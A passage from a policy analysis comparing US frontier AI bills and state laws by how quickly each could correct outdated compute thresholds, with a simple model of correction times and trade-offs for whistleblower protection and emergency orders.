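| June draft | Computing and revenue thresholds | Content of frameworks, methods for audits | Most frontier AI duties and preemption, after three years | States regulate alone after expiry | Neither at first; tightening after expiry |
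| FRONTIER Act | Minimum thresholds, limits on states | Content of frameworks, licences for verifiers, higher thresholds | Individual emergency orders | Duties and preemption continue | Loosening |
| Senate draft | Duty of care | Power to block models, extent undecided | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear |
| Federal floor | Minimum thresholds | As in the FRONTIER Act | Individual emergency orders | Duties continue and states can add to them | Tightening |
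| No federal statute | State thresholds | Some details, mainly in New York | No federal duties or limits to expire | State laws continue | Tightening |

The last row assumes that developers follow the strictest state, so the first state to tighten a rule changes it for everyone. It also assumes that the state laws survive any further lawsuits from the Justice Department.

### What supporters and critics say about revision

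The sponsors have mostly argued for uniform rules that last. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the main reasons that Obernolte and Trahan gave for the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork". He also warned that "the window to get AI policy right is closing". If he is right, Congress may not get a chance to fix the bill's mistakes later.

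Obernolte came closer to discussing revision when he said that Congress must ensure that its framework "keeps pace" with AI, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The yearly reviews in his bill serve that aim, but the one-way threshold does not. In a guide to the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That is plausible for testing methods. The guide also compared the draft to the Clean Air Act, because state attorneys general would help enforce it and the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". But only federal institutions could change the text that those attorneys general would enforce, whereas California could write its own standards under the Clean Air Act.

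Companies and their advisers have focused on cost and coverage. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes supporters' argument that one federal baseline would reduce fragmentation and help innovation. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) told businesses that most companies that only use AI would not face the draft's frontier requirements. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked the FRONTIER Act's spending test because it leaves start-ups alone, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But that test could go out of date, since a small company might build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion.

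Industry was not united behind the June draft. The Washington Examiner found opponents among industry, labour and civil society groups. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected it to fail in committee or on the House floor, partly because of objections from industry and from the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission.

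Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the clearest argument based on ease of revision. He told Roll Call that a federal ceiling would stop state lawmakers from dealing with new harms "in an era of fast-moving technology". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected more to the draft's substance. He welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general had made an argument like Carson's in November 2025, telling Congress that a changing technology needed agile regulation and that states were well placed to provide it.

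Safety groups liked the FRONTIER Act better. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it "the strongest federal frontier bill to date" in comments that Capitol Releases published, though he did not think it perfect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

Each side in this debate raises ease of revision mostly where it helps its own case. Carson wants room to add protections, and when the sponsors talk about agility, they are referring to private auditors. Whether an official can raise a threshold, lower it, or do both deserves more attention than it has had.

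### A range of correction times

The cases in earlier sections suggest rough ranges for how long each institution would take to correct a threshold:

- Congress would take 2 to 25 years. It needed 20 months to reverse the court ruling on Microsoft's emails and 25 years to repair the chemicals act after the asbestos decision.
- The Under Secretary would take 1 to 5 years to raise a threshold. The FCC has made major rules in six to nine months, while the average major rule took four years, and the FRONTIER Act adds a 180-day wait.
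- A state would take 1 to 8 years. California could pass a well-supported bill in a year, but its furniture rule changed more than seven years after the first bills to fix it.

Three states have frontier laws. If each took a year on average to change its threshold and acted independently, the first to lower it would do so after about four months, and the last to raise it would do so after about 22 months. If each took eight years on average, the last would need nearly 15 years. The states may wait for one another, as New York partly did when it copied California's text, so the slow estimate for the first state is the full eight years.

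Under a federal floor, either Congress or a state can correct a weak threshold, so their rates of correction add. If Congress takes 25 years on average and the states take eight, the combined rate is 1/25 + 1/8, or 0.165 a year, for an average wait of about six years. The Under Secretary and all three states must act to relax a strict threshold.

For the June draft, the short estimate assumes that preemption expires. A flaw would then remain for 18 months on average before the sunset, and a state could act within a few months after that. The long estimate assumes that Congress keeps renewing the law without reviewing it, as it did for years with the ban on internet taxes. The Senate figures are mostly guesses. A power to block models might make it possible to deal with a dangerous one in six months, but a badly drafted duty of care could last as long as other mistakes in federal law.

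The table shows the earlier model's results for these ranges over the first five years, assuming that every threshold starts out right and stays right for two years on average (λ = 0.5).

| Option | Threshold misses dangerous models: years to correct | Share of time out of date | Threshold catches harmless models: years to correct | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | 2–25 | 40–61% | 2–25 | 40–61% |
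| FRONTIER Act | 2–25 | 40–61% | 1–5 | 29–52% |
| Senate draft | 0.5–25 | 18–61% | 1–25 | 29–61% |
| Federal floor | 0.3–6 | 12–53% | 2.1–15.4 | 41–59% |
| No federal statute | 0.3–8 | 13–56% | 1.8–14.7 | 39–59% |

The highest percentages look close together because the period is short. A threshold starts out correct, so even one that nobody ever corrected would be out of date for only 63 per cent of the first five years. Over ten years, the FRONTIER Act's range for missed dangerous models would be 45 to 76 per cent, and the floor's would be 12 to 64 per cent.

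#### Rankings that hold and rankings that flip

The ranges overlap almost everywhere, so they can't identify a single best option. But in some comparisons, one option ranks higher whatever numbers one picks, because it includes every route to a correction that the other has, plus more.

Under a federal floor, a weak threshold can be corrected at least as fast as under a federal ceiling or no federal statute, because either Congress or the states can tighten it. A threshold that is too strict can be corrected no faster under a floor than under the alternatives, because both the Under Secretary and the states must relax it. Under a ceiling, only the Under Secretary has to act, and with no federal statute, only the states do.

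This assumes that states would keep acting at the same pace under a federal floor, but a floor might persuade state legislators that Congress has already dealt with the problem. With the figures above, the floor's advantage over having no federal statute would disappear if it slowed the states by somewhere between a sixth and a third. A weak threshold would still be corrected faster under a floor than under a ceiling unless the states stopped acting altogether.

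The comparison between the FRONTIER Act and no federal statute can go either way. The states would usually tighten rules faster than Congress, but not if Congress took two years and the states took five. The Under Secretary would usually loosen rules faster than the states, but a five-year rulemaking would be slower than prompt action by three states. If the June draft expired and states took over, they would correct a weak threshold at least as fast as it would be corrected under the FRONTIER Act. That advantage would disappear if Congress renewed the June draft automatically. The Senate draft could be the fastest or the slowest, for both tightening and loosening, so nobody can sensibly rank it until there is a text.

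If the technology moved faster or slower, every percentage in the table would change, but options that start equally right would stay in the same order, because a rule that is corrected sooner always spends less time out of date. The pace of the technology matters a great deal, however, when one rule starts out better than another.

### When the better rule should win

Suppose a rule prevents an amount of harm b each year while it fits, and a fraction k of that amount when it is out of date. If it is out of date for a share s of the time, it prevents on average

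b × (1 − (1 − k)s)

each year. A better but stickier rule should win if this figure is higher for it than for the rule that is easier to revise. The next table shows how much better it has to be while it fits. It compares a rule that takes 25 years to correct with one that takes two, over five years, and assumes that both start right.

| | An outdated rule prevents nothing | An outdated rule still prevents half as much |
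|---|---|---|
| A rule fits for two years on average | 52% better | 15% better |
| A rule fits for ten years on average | 11% better | 5% better |

Protection for whistleblowers belongs in the bottom row, because firing someone for reporting a danger will probably mean much the same thing in 2035 as it does now. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for managing catastrophic risk, while the June draft would protect all employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. Even if Congress would take 25 years to amend this broader protection, it should pass it if doing so prevented at least 11 per cent more harm than a state law that was easier to change. The case for the federal law is stronger because engineers need to trust that the protection will last.

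A computing threshold belongs in the top row. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations might be better than one of 10^26, but it would be hard to show that it prevents 50% more harm, and both could be wrong in two years. Ease of revision should therefore decide the choice. Congress should choose an acceptable threshold that an official can raise or lower, rather than a slightly better one that only Congress can lower.

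If an outdated threshold still covers the largest developers, the required margin falls to 15 per cent. A well-designed federal audit might meet that margin. Its supporters would need to explain why audits would reveal more than the disclosures states already require. Illinois will soon provide some evidence, since most of its law, which includes audits, takes effect in January 2027.

The margins do not work for irreversible harm, because the formula assumes later years can make up for a year of harm. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the best example. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI incident that costs $200 billion, and the orders would stop one such incident in ten. They would prevent an average of $200 million in damage a year, before counting deaths. If an outdated reporting threshold cost the public $50 million a year, Congress should accept the statute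 that is harder to revise to get the orders. These figures are invented, and someone who thought the orders would stop one incident in a hundred would reach the opposite conclusion.

Congress does not have to make that trade, though, unless the bill cannot pass without it. The emergency orders would work just as well with a federal floor as with a ceiling, and the Under Secretary could review the same evidence with the power to lower thresholds as well as raise them. The smallest useful amendment to the FRONTIER Act would replace "increase" with "adjust" in the clause on thresholds and make a matching change to the biennial review. The bill already gives developers some protection against sudden changes by requiring public comment and a 180-day wait.
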